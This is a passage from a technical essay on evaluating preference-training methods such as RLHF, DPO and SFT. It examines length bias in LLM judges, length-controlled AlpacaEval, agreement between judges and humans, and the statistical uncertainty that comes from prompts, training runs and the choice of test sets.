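For instruction following, text-davinci-003 wrote the reference answers for all three of Kirk's test sets, but it may be better at some tasks than at others. If it often skipped a step in Sequential Instructions, every model's win rate would rise on that set. This may be why five of the six methods that Janiak and colleagues tested scored higher for factuality on Sequential Instructions than on familiar prompts.

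The safety tests in the same study show this more clearly. For familiar harmful requests, Janiak and colleagues took the references from PKU-SafeRLHF. For the two unfamiliar sets, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor, they had Llama 3.1 70B write the references and then corrected them by hand. They describe the DataAdvisor references as highly detailed and proactive. From the familiar requests to DataAdvisor, the PPO model's rate of harmful answers fell from 5.2% to 2.0%, but its proactivity score also fell, from 67.2% to 32.8%. The lower proactivity score could mean that the model's refusals were less helpful on unfamiliar requests, or only that the references were harder to beat. Llama 3.1 70B was also the judge, so any preference for its own style would lower scores on the unfamiliar sets but not on the familiar one.

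### Longer answers win

In *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), answers from the SFT model averaged 278 characters, those from best-of-16 averaged 570 and those from PPO averaged 637. (The paper gives the last figure in tokens, presumably by mistake, since the models could write at most 300 tokens.) Asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model named five things in one sentence, while the PPO model wrote a numbered list with an explanation of each.

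Kirk and colleagues tested models from this project, and on instruction following the models rank in the same order by performance and by length, from RLHF down to SFT. Length may not have decided the comparisons, because better answers to such questions are often longer. But on summaries, where the training data kept all answers short and GPT-4 was told to look for concision, best-of-16 beat RLHF.

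People like longer answers too. In the human evaluation by Dubois and colleagues, crowdworkers preferred the 7-billion-parameter PPO model's answers to the reference answers 55.1% of the time, and ChatGPT's 52.9% of the time. The researchers thought this surprising result arose because they had asked ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters. Without that limit, and with a slightly different automatic judge, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the PPO model 44%. A judge that imitates human raters well will therefore reproduce their preference for length. Whether this is a bias depends on whether the extra text helps the user.

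How far length alone can take a method became clear in an experiment by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained LLaMA 7B models with ordinary PPO on three datasets, then repeated the training with a reward that ignored content:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer reaches the target length $L$, which is set between 120 and 250 tokens. The table shows win rates against the SFT model on 500 held-out prompts per dataset, according to AlpacaFarm's automatic judges.

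| Dataset | PPO with a learned reward | PPO with the length reward | Longest of eight SFT answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length reward did about as well as a reward model trained on preferences. Singhal and colleagues also compared PPO and SFT answers of similar length and found that factors other than length accounted for only 2% of PPO's gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. But the last column of the table shows that length doesn't explain everything. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Training for length must have changed the answers in other ways that the judges liked.

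### A habit that carries over to every test set

Singhal's test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, but a habit of writing longer responses hardly depends on the topic. A policy that has learned to explain each item in a list will do so whether the prompt is about causes of stress, job interviews or laundry.

Suppose M and M′ give equally good answers, but M's are one unit longer. With a length bias of $b = 0.6$, M wins 65% of head-to-head comparisons on the familiar prompts. It also wins 65% on every new set of prompts where the judge has the same bias, and 71% where the bias is 0.9. The two models are still tied on quality, and M wins more often only because the judge favours longer answers, yet by most measures M generalises perfectly. If the users behind one of the new test sets with a bias of 0.6 prefer brief answers as strongly as the judge prefers long ones,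 M would win only 35% of comparisons judged by those users, while its benchmark win rate would still be 65%.

An automatic judge can rate even a very bad answer highly. Researchers have obtained high win rates on automatic benchmarks by giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt.

The results of Janiak and colleagues are consistent with such a habit. The next table gives each method's percentage scores for conciseness and factuality on unfamiliar instructions, ordered from least to most concise on AlpacaEval.

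| Method | Conciseness, AlpacaEval | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Conciseness, Sequential | Factuality, Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.6 | 66.2 | 29.6 | 85.0 |
| KTO | 31.9 | 66.9 | 37.9 | 85.8 |
| Best-of-16 | 33.5 | 62.6 | 37.3 | 82.9 |
| ORPO | 44.1 | 62.1 | 52.9 | 81.1 |
| SFT | 48.7 | 60.5 | 58.0 | 75.8 |
| PPO | 56.1 | 58.9 | 55.0 | 75.4 |

On the unfamiliar prompts, the wordier methods generally scored higher for factuality. The rank correlation between conciseness and factuality is −0.94 on AlpacaEval and −0.77 on Sequential Instructions, but only about −0.1 on the familiar prompts. The judge may have given more credit for detail on the unfamiliar prompts, in which case DPO and KTO scored well for factuality there partly because their answers were longer. Or these prompts may have needed longer answers, which is plausible for instructions with several steps, because the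 researchers counted completeness as part of factuality. Six methods that share a base model are too few to show which explanation is right, but human raters could find out by checking the claims in a sample of long and short answers.

### Removing length by regression

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference answers. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

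$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{sd}}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

In this formula, $m$ is the model under test, $b$ the baseline that writes the reference answers, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ are their answers to prompt $x$. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the model's general advantage. The second term is the effect of length. In it, $\mathrm{sd}$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\tanh$ levels off, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one. The last term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each prompt. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and averaged the resulting probabilities over all prompts.

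Suppose the first and last terms add up to −0.5 on some prompt, the length coefficient is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.61, which raises the predicted chance of a win from 38% to 53%.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer either as briefly as possible or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also changed the ranking of models. Open models trained with RLHF dropped the most, as one would expect if their developers had been optimising for length, perhaps unknowingly.

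The researchers then compared the benchmark's ranking of 38 models with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. Length control raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this increase is moderate (bootstrap p = 0.07). A high correlation over 38 very different models is also little evidence that the benchmark can rank two fine-tuned versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers acknowledge that Arena users may share the judge's preference for answers that look polished.

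The correction only partly solves the problem. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* trained a Llama 3 model to obey requests for a particular length, and changing only the requested length moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. A six-point difference would be a respectable result in many comparisons of alignment methods. Regression can also overcorrect, because it doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail. If one method trains a model to include a necessary warning that its rival omits, the regression may attribute some of the warning's benefit to length.

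Kirk and colleagues used AlpacaEval before this length correction existed. Applying it to a claim about generalisation would require fitting the regression separately on familiar and new prompts, because judges may not favour length equally in both. A clear difference between the two length coefficients would mean that the judge's standard had changed.

### Agreement with human raters

Researchers usually defend an automatic judge by showing that it agrees with people. Kirk and colleagues first had GPT-4 label pairs of summaries that people had already compared. It matched the human choice on 71.7% of Reddit pairs and 65.5% of news pairs, about as often as human annotators agree with one another on these datasets. The news prompts were out of distribution, so this check does cover new prompts.

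Lower accuracy on news still matters for the comparison, even if human disagreement is the cause. If a judge picks the wrong answer at random with probability $e$, a true win rate $w$ becomes

$$w' = e + (1-2e)\,w$$

Suppose the judge's error rate $e$ is 20% on familiar prompts and 30% on new ones, and that two models have true win rates of 70% and 30% on both. The stronger model's measured win rate falls from 62% to 58%, while the weaker one's rises from 38% to 42%. The stronger model appears to generalise worse, although neither model's true win rate has changed and the judge favours neither model.

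A judge that agrees with human labellers on existing pairs may also agree with them less on answers from the models under test. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from SFT models. On summaries from RLHF models, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. GPT-4 is a much better judge than ROUGE, but its agreement with labellers could also differ between methods, so a check should include answers from every method in the comparison.

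Kirk's second check, the small one with 25 prompts per test set, did this for summaries. Kirk and colleagues concluded from agreement rates of 69% to 74% that GPT-4 was a good proxy for people. But an agreement rate doesn't reveal which way the disagreements went. That follows, approximately, from combining it with the win rates from GPT-4 and from the human raters:

| Summaries | Agreement | Human chose the model, GPT-4 the reference | GPT-4 chose the model, human the reference |
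|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, Reddit | 69% | 19.5% | 11.5% |
| SFT, Reddit | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| RLHF, news | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| SFT, news | 72% | 25% | 3% |

For SFT, agreement was 72% on both Reddit posts and news. The disagreements balanced out on Reddit, but on news nearly all of them went against the SFT model. If this pattern held in a larger sample, GPT-4 would be underrating SFT on the out-of-distribution prompts, making RLHF seem to generalise better than it does. With only 25 articles, the pattern may be due to chance, but we can't rule out bias either.

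Kirk and colleagues did no such check for instruction following, because earlier work had validated the AlpacaEval judge. That work could not have covered Sequential Instructions, which they created. Their best evidence that RLHF generalises better therefore comes from prompts on which nobody had compared the judge with people. For related models and prompts, the AlpacaFarm study by Dubois and colleagues found that its automatic judges agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth human rater.

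Janiak and colleagues ran a larger validation in which expert annotators labelled 1,920 question-answer pairs using the judge's criteria. Agreement with the judge was 98.4% on safety and 84.8% on proactivity. They reported agreement for each quality but not for each test set, so a judge that was excellent on familiar prompts and mediocre on new ones could have produced the same figures. High agreement is also easier to reach when nearly all answers fall into one category. The DPO model gave harmful answers to only 1.5% of the familiar harmful requests, so a judge that labelled every answer safe would have been correct on 98.5% of those answers.

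The scoring rule counts a tie with the reference as a success, so a model's score can rise just because the judge declares more ties. Suppose the judge rates a model better than the reference on 45% of familiar prompts, equal on 15% and worse on 40%, which gives a score of 60%. On new prompts the judge is less certain, and rates the model better on 35%, equal on 35% and worse on 30%. The score rises to 70%, although the model's lead over the reference is five points in both cases. Reporting ties separately would make this visible.

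### When a shared bias cancels

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that an imperfect judge is good enough for comparing two methods, because both face the same judge and the same references. Much of this is right. In log-odds, M's lead over M′ is

$$(q_M - q_{M'}) + b\,(\ell_M - \ell_{M'})$$

The reference answers have dropped out, and the judge's length bias also cancels if both methods write answers of the same length. If the lengths differ, subtracting M's lead on familiar prompts from its lead on new ones still cancels the bias, provided that the bias and the difference in length are the same on both sets. Such a bias can therefore make M look like the better model without making its lead larger on new prompts.

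The defence fails if the bias or the difference in length changes with the prompts. Suppose RLHF's answers are 0.8 units longer than SFT's and equally good, and the bias $b$ rises from 0.5 on familiar prompts to 0.9 on new ones. RLHF's head-to-head win rate then climbs from 60% to 67%. The rise of about 3.5 points that Kirk and colleagues found on AlpacaEval would take an increase of only 0.15 in log-odds, starting from 60%. Longer RLHF answers or a slightly stronger bias towards length could supply that.

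The comparison also fails if only one method was trained on the judge's preferences. Kirk's experiments with OPT models carry this risk, because the reward model that served as judge was trained on all the Reddit preference pairs, including those used to train the policies' own reward models. Errors that both reward models learned from the same labels would favour RLHF and best-of-N over SFT, on familiar and unfamiliar posts alike. Stiennon and colleagues found one such error in their own reward model. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

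Human comparisons of the two methods on the new prompts, with answers of similar length, would avoid most of these problems and needn't be expensive. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to evaluate one model on all 805 AlpacaEval prompts. At that rate, evaluating both RLHF and SFT on the 533 prompts of Sequential Instructions would cost about $320.

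## How much a few test sets and training runs can show

Paying people to compare RLHF and SFT on Sequential Instructions would show which of two particular models they prefer on 533 particular prompts. The fourth premise goes further, because the result must recur with other prompts, other training runs and other test sets. A simple model separates these sources of luck:

$$\hat g_{t,r} = \mu + a_t + b_r + \varepsilon_{t,r}$$

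Here $\hat g_{t,r}$ is the observed gain of method M over M′ on test set $t$ after training run $r$, and $\mu$ is the average gain over all the test sets and runs that the claim covers. The test-set effect $a_t$ is how much more or less test set $t$ favours M than the average test set does, and the training-run effect $b_r$ is the corresponding difference for run $r$. The noise term $\varepsilon_{t,r}$ comes from the particular prompts and the randomness in the models' answers.

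A claim that M generalises better is a claim about $\mu$. If researchers average the gain over $T$ test sets of $n$ prompts each and $R$ training runs, the standard error of that average, its typical distance from $\mu$, is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{\rho^2}{R} + \frac{s^2}{Tn}}$$

where $\tau$, $\rho$ and $s$ are the standard deviations of the gain across test sets, training runs and single prompts. Suppose they are 4, 2 and 60 percentage points. The last figure is large because each prompt yields only a win or a loss.

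| Design | Prompts in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 test sets of 800 prompts, 1 run | 1,600 | 3.8 points |
| 2 test sets of 8,000 prompts, 1 run | 16,000 | 3.5 points |
| 10 test sets of 160 prompts, 1 run | 1,600 | 2.8 points |
| 10 test sets of 160 prompts, 3 runs | 1,600 | 2.3 points |

Spreading the original 1,600 prompts over ten test sets reduces the uncertainty in the estimate by one point, whereas using ten times as many prompts from the same two test sets reduces it by only 0.3 points. Even among papers that report error bars, most report bars that cover only the noise from prompts.

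### Noise from the prompts

If a model wins a share $p$ of $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The standard error of the difference between win rates on two separate test sets is $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2}$, where $\mathrm{SE}_1$ and $\mathrm{SE}_2$ are the standard errors of the two win rates.

The test sets that Janiak and colleagues reused from Kirk's study contain 1,033 familiar instructions and 805 AlpacaEval prompts. At win rates near 50%, the standard errors are 1.6 points for the first set and 1.8 for the second, and the standard error of the difference between them is 2.35 points. The rise of about 3.5 points in RLHF's head-to-head win rate is therefore 1.5 standard errors, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 8 points. Kirk and colleagues do not state how many prompts they scored for their win rates. They used 500 prompts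 for their diversity measures. If they also scored 500 from each set for the win rates, the standard error of the difference was 3.2 points, only slightly less than the rise.

Best-of-16 also gained about 3.5 points over SFT, but this isn't an independent replication because both comparisons used the same SFT model and prompts. If AlpacaEval happened to include many prompts that this SFT model answers badly, both win rates would rise.

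A result can be inconclusive even when the effect is real. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of 3.5 points at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 3,200 prompts in each set. The existing sets give them that chance only for changes of about 6.6 points or more.

Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to get more precision from the same prompts. When two models answer the same questions, researchers should subtract their scores question by question before they average. The standard error of the difference is then

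$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A,s_B)}$$

with $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the two models' scores on a question. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so the correlation is usually positive and the last term reduces the error at no cost. A head-to-head win rate is already a paired comparison. Pairing can't reduce the error in its change from familiar to new prompts, because the two test sets share no prompts.

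Testing two methods on the same prompts can make the comparison of their generalisation gaps more precise. Janiak and colleagues found a factuality gap on AlpacaEval of 18.8 points for PPO and 13.5 for SFT. If the four scores behind these gaps were independent, the difference of 5.3 points would have a standard error of 3.1 and would not be statistically significant by the usual test. If the two models' results on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.4, the standard error would fall to 2.4 and the difference would be significant. Readers can't work out the correlation from the percentages alone, so papers should report it or release the judge's verdict on every prompt.

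Significance tests would also need to allow for the number of comparisons. Six methods form 15 pairs, and comparing each pair's gaps on two unfamiliar instruction sets and two qualities, factuality and conciseness, gives 60 differences. If the methods did not differ at all, about three would still pass a 5% test by chance.

Miller's formula for planning an evaluation gives the number of questions $n$ that researchers need to detect a difference $\delta$:

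$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\big)}{\delta^2}$$

The first factor is 7.85 for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. The variance $\omega^2$ measures how much the difference between the models' expected scores varies from question to question. $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's score varies when it answers the same question again, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per question. Miller's example needs 969 questions to detect a difference of three points, and he recommends at least 1,000 for new evaluations. However, the variance he uses, 1/9, corresponds to a correlation of one third between the models, not the one half he states, which would require only about 730 questions. The example also assumes finely graded scores and no randomness in the answers. If the scores are instead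 wins and losses, with win rates near 50% and a correlation of 0.4, detecting the same difference takes about 2,600 prompts.

Drawing several answers per prompt is an easier way to reduce part of the noise. If questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance of a model's average score by a third, and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to remove randomness, because this changes the model under test. In his true-or-false example, it also triples the variance between questions.

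All these formulas treat prompts as independent draws, but test sets often contain groups of related questions. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which first adds up the deviations from the average score $\bar s$ within each group $c$ and then squares the group totals:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^{2}}$$

If a model tends to succeed or fail on whole groups of questions, the deviations within a group mostly have the same sign, so they add up to large totals and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages, it was 1.88 times the ordinary one.

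Sequential Instructions may have hidden groups of this kind. Kirk and colleagues had text-davinci-003 write the instructions in lists of 20, and instructions from the same list may resemble each other. For groups of $m$ prompts with an average correlation $c$ between their results, the error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)c}$. With lists of 20, a correlation of only 0.05 raises the error by 40%. Kirk and colleagues also told the model to vary its verbs and types of task, which may have kept the correlation near zero.

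Researchers seldom make such corrections. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, points out that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who reports that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of the AlpacaEval comparison, the correct standard error would be between 3.9 and 5.9 points, not 2.35.

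Even a correct standard error only measures uncertainty about the average score on prompts of the same kind. Miller assumes that the questions are a random sample from an infinite pool of similar questions. A small standard error on 10,000 news articles is therefore a reason to trust the average score for other news articles, but not for contracts.

### Training the same method again

A training run depends on chance as well. The random seed sets the order of the examples, the starting values of any new layers and, in RLHF, the answers that the policy tries. Suppose each method's win rate has a standard deviation of two points between runs. The difference between one run of M and one run of M′ then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, even if the methods are equally good. Averaging three runs of each method reduces this to 1.6 points, and averaging five reduces it to 1.3.

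Few researchers have measured how much the results of preference training vary between runs. Kirk and colleagues report, without figures, that in their experiments with OPT models they saw little variation between seeds for SFT and RLHF but more for reward models, as Stiennon and colleagues had before them. This is reassuring about reinforcement learning but less so about RLHF as a whole, because errors in a reward model carry over to the policies trained with it. Ten policies trained with the same reward model may behave alike and share its errors. Measuring how much RLHF as a whole varies therefore requires training a new reward model for each run.

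Training runs may also differ much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same examples to classify whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

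BERT is far smaller than current assistants, and this was a classification task, so the range across preference-training runs may be much narrower. But the experiment shows stable results on familiar prompts don't guarantee stable results on new ones. In the model of the observed gain, the effect of a run then depends on the test set, so researchers have to repeat the tests on unfamiliar prompts for every run.

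Few comparisons of alignment methods train each method more than once. The AlpacaFarm team had released one model for each stage of training, so Kirk's main evidence for RLHF's advantage under a large distribution shift comes from a single RLHF model and a single SFT model. Jian and Yang averaged over three runs, though with models of at most 1 billion parameters. Mandal and Sasnauskas gave standard errors from five runs for their reward models. The obvious reason for training only once is cost, and researchers may be unable to afford five large RLHF runs. They can still repeat the comparison at a smaller scale, or repeat only the method that seems to perform best.

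*A Calibrated Instrument* uses another easy check, called a null test. It applies the procedure for comparing different models to two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The equivalent for alignment methods would be to compare two runs of SFT as if they were different methods. If one run scores three points higher than the other on new prompts, a 3.5-point lead for RLHF is unremarkable.

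### From three test sets to a fourth

Test-set effects are harder to reduce, since no number of prompts or training runs averages them out. Suppose M gains 2, 6 and 10 points over M′ on three unfamiliar test sets, each large enough for noise from prompts to be negligible. The average gain $\bar g$ is 6 points and the standard deviation $s_g$ of the three gains is 4. For $k$ test sets, the 95% interval for the average gain over all such test sets is

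$$\bar g \pm t_{k-1}\,\frac{s_g}{\sqrt{k}}$$

and the 95% prediction interval for the gain on one further test set is

$$\bar g \pm t_{k-1}\,s_g\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

The multiplier $t_{k-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution and allows for the uncertainty in $s_g$. It is 4.3 for three test sets and 2.3 for ten.

| Test sets | Average gain | 95% interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for the next set |
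|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | −4 to 16 | −14 to 26 |
| 10, with the same spread | 6 | 3 to 9 | −3.5 to 15.5 |

M gained on all three test sets, but these results are compatible with an average gain of zero and with a loss of 14 points on a fourth set. Results from ten test sets make it clear that M gains on average. They still don't guarantee a gain on the next set, because the gain varies from set to set, and testing on more sets gives a better estimate of that variation but doesn't reduce it.

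With two test sets, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain extends 12.7 standard errors on either side of the average. If the gains are 4 and 8 points, the interval runs from −19 to 31. One test set gives no interval, because a single gain doesn't show how much gains vary between test sets.

These intervals assume that the test sets are a random sample of the situations that matter, which they never are. Researchers pick benchmarks that are free, well known, in English and easy to score, and they may drop one on which their method did badly. Suppose M and M′ are equally good on average and the gain varies between test sets with a standard deviation of 4 points. Researchers who try ten test sets and report the three best will, on average, report a gain of 4.3 points. Even without such selection, a set of convenient benchmarks can favour one method, so the interval is best treated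 as a minimum for the uncertainty.

Some researchers would reject this way of counting. If a developer's assistant will only summarise news, answer customers' questions and draft emails, three test sets that represent those tasks cover the whole population of tasks. The only remaining noise comes from prompts and training runs, so the developer can be much more confident. But this argument doesn't apply to a paper that draws a conclusion about "new inputs" in general.

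### Small suites in recent papers

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to undo the loss of diversity that RLHF causes. Their method, CD-RLHF, adds a second reward, based on novelty. A small network predicts the model's internal representation of the text after the next token, and the network's error measures how novel that text is. Whenever the policy picks a token other than the most probable one, it receives the second reward, which grows with this error.

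The CD-RLHF paper describes policies trained on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and reports that the method "demonstrates strong generalization capability". Its only out-of-distribution evidence for this claim comes from MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and uses GPT-4 to score every answer from 1 to 10.

| Base model | RLHF | CD-RLHF | Gain, first turn | Gain, second turn | Gain overall |
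|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5.35 | 5.68 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.75 | 5.96 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.71 | 4.18 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.98 | 6.08 | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.10 |

The scores have no error bars. If the difference between the two methods' scores on a question has a standard deviation of two points, the standard error over 80 questions is 0.22, and the overall gains are between half a standard error and two standard errors. There are more than 80 answers, since one of the paper's win rates, 21.875%, is exactly 35 out of 160 comparisons, presumably one for each turn. But the second turn continues the first, so the two form a cluster and give less information than two separate questions.

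The strongest part of this evidence is that all four base models improved. Each required its own training run, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain all four gains. But every model answered the same 80 questions, so the test-set effect $a_t$ is the same in each row as far as it depends on the questions and the judge. If MT-Bench scores favour the more varied writing that CD-RLHF encourages, additional base models would show the gain too. Sun and colleagues therefore have good evidence that their method does slightly better on MT-Bench, but almost none about how it would do on other unfamiliar prompts.

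Mandal and Sasnauskas describe two unfamiliar datasets, named in their introduction as HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench. Their robust training has a mathematical guarantee, which might seem to make it less dependent on test sets. At each step, the algorithm gives more weight to the examples in the current batch on which the model does worst, within a limit on how unequal the weights can be. They proved that, for linear reward models, it comes close to the best possible result for the worst distribution within that limit.

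However, the algorithm can only reweight examples it already has. It prepares a model for a new mixture of familiar prompts, such as more reasoning questions and less small talk, but it can't increase the weight of a prompt unlike anything in the training data. Experiments are needed to show whether robustness to new mixtures carries over to new kinds of prompts, and two datasets leave the answer very uncertain. The paper's results by task show the clearest improvement on reasoning. This is useful for forming a hypothesis, but the subsets of one benchmark usually share a format and collection method, so they are weaker evidence than separate datasets.

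### What larger comparisons found

Research on image recognition went through a similar phase. For years, papers proposed algorithms for domain generalisation, in which a model trains on several kinds of images, such as photographs and cartoons, and is then tested on another kind, such as sketches. Most of these papers reported an improvement over earlier work. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test with seven datasets. They tried the same number of random settings for each algorithm and repeated the whole procedure three times to obtain error bars.

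Under these conditions, none of the specialised algorithms beat ordinary training on all the available images by more than one point on average. Much of the apparent progress had come from differences in tuning, network design and how researchers picked the final model. Some researchers had not reported how they picked it, which matters because anyone who uses the new images to pick a model is no longer testing it on unfamiliar data.

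Kirk and colleagues avoided that mistake by choosing their settings on familiar posts only. But DomainBed suggests that when a paper tunes its own new alignment method carefully and takes the settings for PPO or DPO from earlier work, any gain may come from the tuning. Nobody has run a comparison on DomainBed's scale for preference training, so we don't know whether specialised methods would keep their lead in one.

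*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed for several popular collections of tasks that the ranking of methods can change substantially with the choice of tasks. A method may therefore become popular because the field happened to settle on benchmarks that suit it. Researchers who use these benchmarks in good faith still get results with the same bias, and repeating the benchmarks in more papers doesn't remove it.

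*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, a larger suite for language that covers five tasks, including sentiment analysis and question answering, with one familiar and three unfamiliar datasets for each. The researchers chose unfamiliar datasets that differ in meaning from the training data and on which models lose a lot of performance. Methods designed for robustness improved little on ordinary fine-tuning. Selecting datasets by performance loss makes the test demanding, but it also makes the average loss on BOSS larger than on a typical new dataset. Because the tasks have correct answers, BOSS also can't show how often a preference gain would disappear.

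### Many prompts, or many kinds of prompts

A benchmark can have thousands of prompts but only a few kinds of prompt. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can adapt to different preferences. They took 1,097 prompts from seven existing datasets and had language models write four answers to each, in clearly different styles. For each answer, they then created a prompt to which it is the best reply, and two paraphrases of that prompt. For example, a short, formal answer about armed robbery is matched with a request for a legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request for a talk to teenagers.

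This procedure produced 13,164 prompts. Each prompt allows three comparisons between the right answer and a wrong one, for a total of 39,492. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly in 69.97% of the comparisons and ranked the right answer first among all four at most 49.27% of the time. The standard error of the 69.97% figure would be 0.2 points if every comparison were independent, and 1.4 points if each group of 12 prompts counted as one observation.

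The true error could be at either end of the range. Paraphrases of the same request surely produce similar results, which increases the error. But a reward model that ignores the request and always ranks the four answers in the same order will get exactly half the comparisons right in every group, so its accuracy won't vary between groups. Llama 3.1 Tülu 3, a model trained with DPO, came fairly close to that 50%, with an accuracy of 55.38%. Computing the error from whole groups, as Miller recommends, accounts for both possibilities.

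RMGAP also has four domains, and its results show how much the effect of the test set depends on which models are compared. The next table gives one model's lead over the other in pairwise accuracy, in percentage points, for two pairs of reward models. The first pair is two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1. The second is URM, a reward model that outputs scores, and Qwen2.5, a general language model used as a verifier.

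| Domain | Skywork on Qwen3 over Skywork on Llama 3.1 | URM over Qwen2.5 verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.07 | −1.15 |
| Writing | 2.01 | 3.59 |
| Reasoning | 2.07 | −1.44 |
| Safety | 1.76 | 1.49 |
| Average | 1.98 | 0.62 |
| 95% prediction interval for a fifth domain | 1.5 to 2.5 | −7.8 to 9.1 |

For the sister models, the lead hardly changes between domains, so four domains are plenty. For two different kinds of reward model, the leader changes from domain to domain, and the average of 0.62 is almost no help in predicting the result in a fifth domain. Alignment methods that train a model in different ways, such as SFT and RLHF, are probably more like the second pair. The number of test sets needed therefore depends on how much the gains vary, and researchers should look at that spread before deciding whether three or five are enough.

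The prediction intervals apply only to further domains that Zhou and Li might build in the same way. All of their prompts are in English, language models wrote all the answers, and the preferences concern five features of style, such as formality and length. RMGAP tests 24 reward models on a deliberately varied set of preferences, so it covers much more than a single test of news summaries, but it still covers only one kind of shift.

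Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), who trained the Tülu 3 family of assistants, used a development suite of benchmarks to make decisions about data and training and kept an unseen suite for the final models. If a method's gain is much smaller on the unseen suite, the developers have probably adapted their choices to the development benchmarks, even if no test prompt entered the training data. But an unseen suite works only once, because the next team will know its results. It also needs as much variety as any other suite, since a withheld benchmark in the same format as a familiar one mainly tests for overfitting to particular questions.

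### Choosing varied test sets

A suite for comparing alignment methods should vary in the ways in which the claim is supposed to hold. Four of them matter for most claims about assistants:

- **Kind of shift.** Some sets should change the prompts and others the standard of preference. A suite that only moves from one source of prompts to another can't show what happens when users want shorter answers than the training labellers did.
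- **Task.** Summaries, advice, instructions with several steps and refusals draw on different abilities, and a method may help with one and harm another.
- **Language.** Kirk's unfamiliar test sets and RMGAP are in English, although many people who use assistants write in other languages.
- **Annotator.** If the same crowdworkers or the same language model judge every test set, their tastes affect all the results in the same direction, and the suite will look more consistent than it should.

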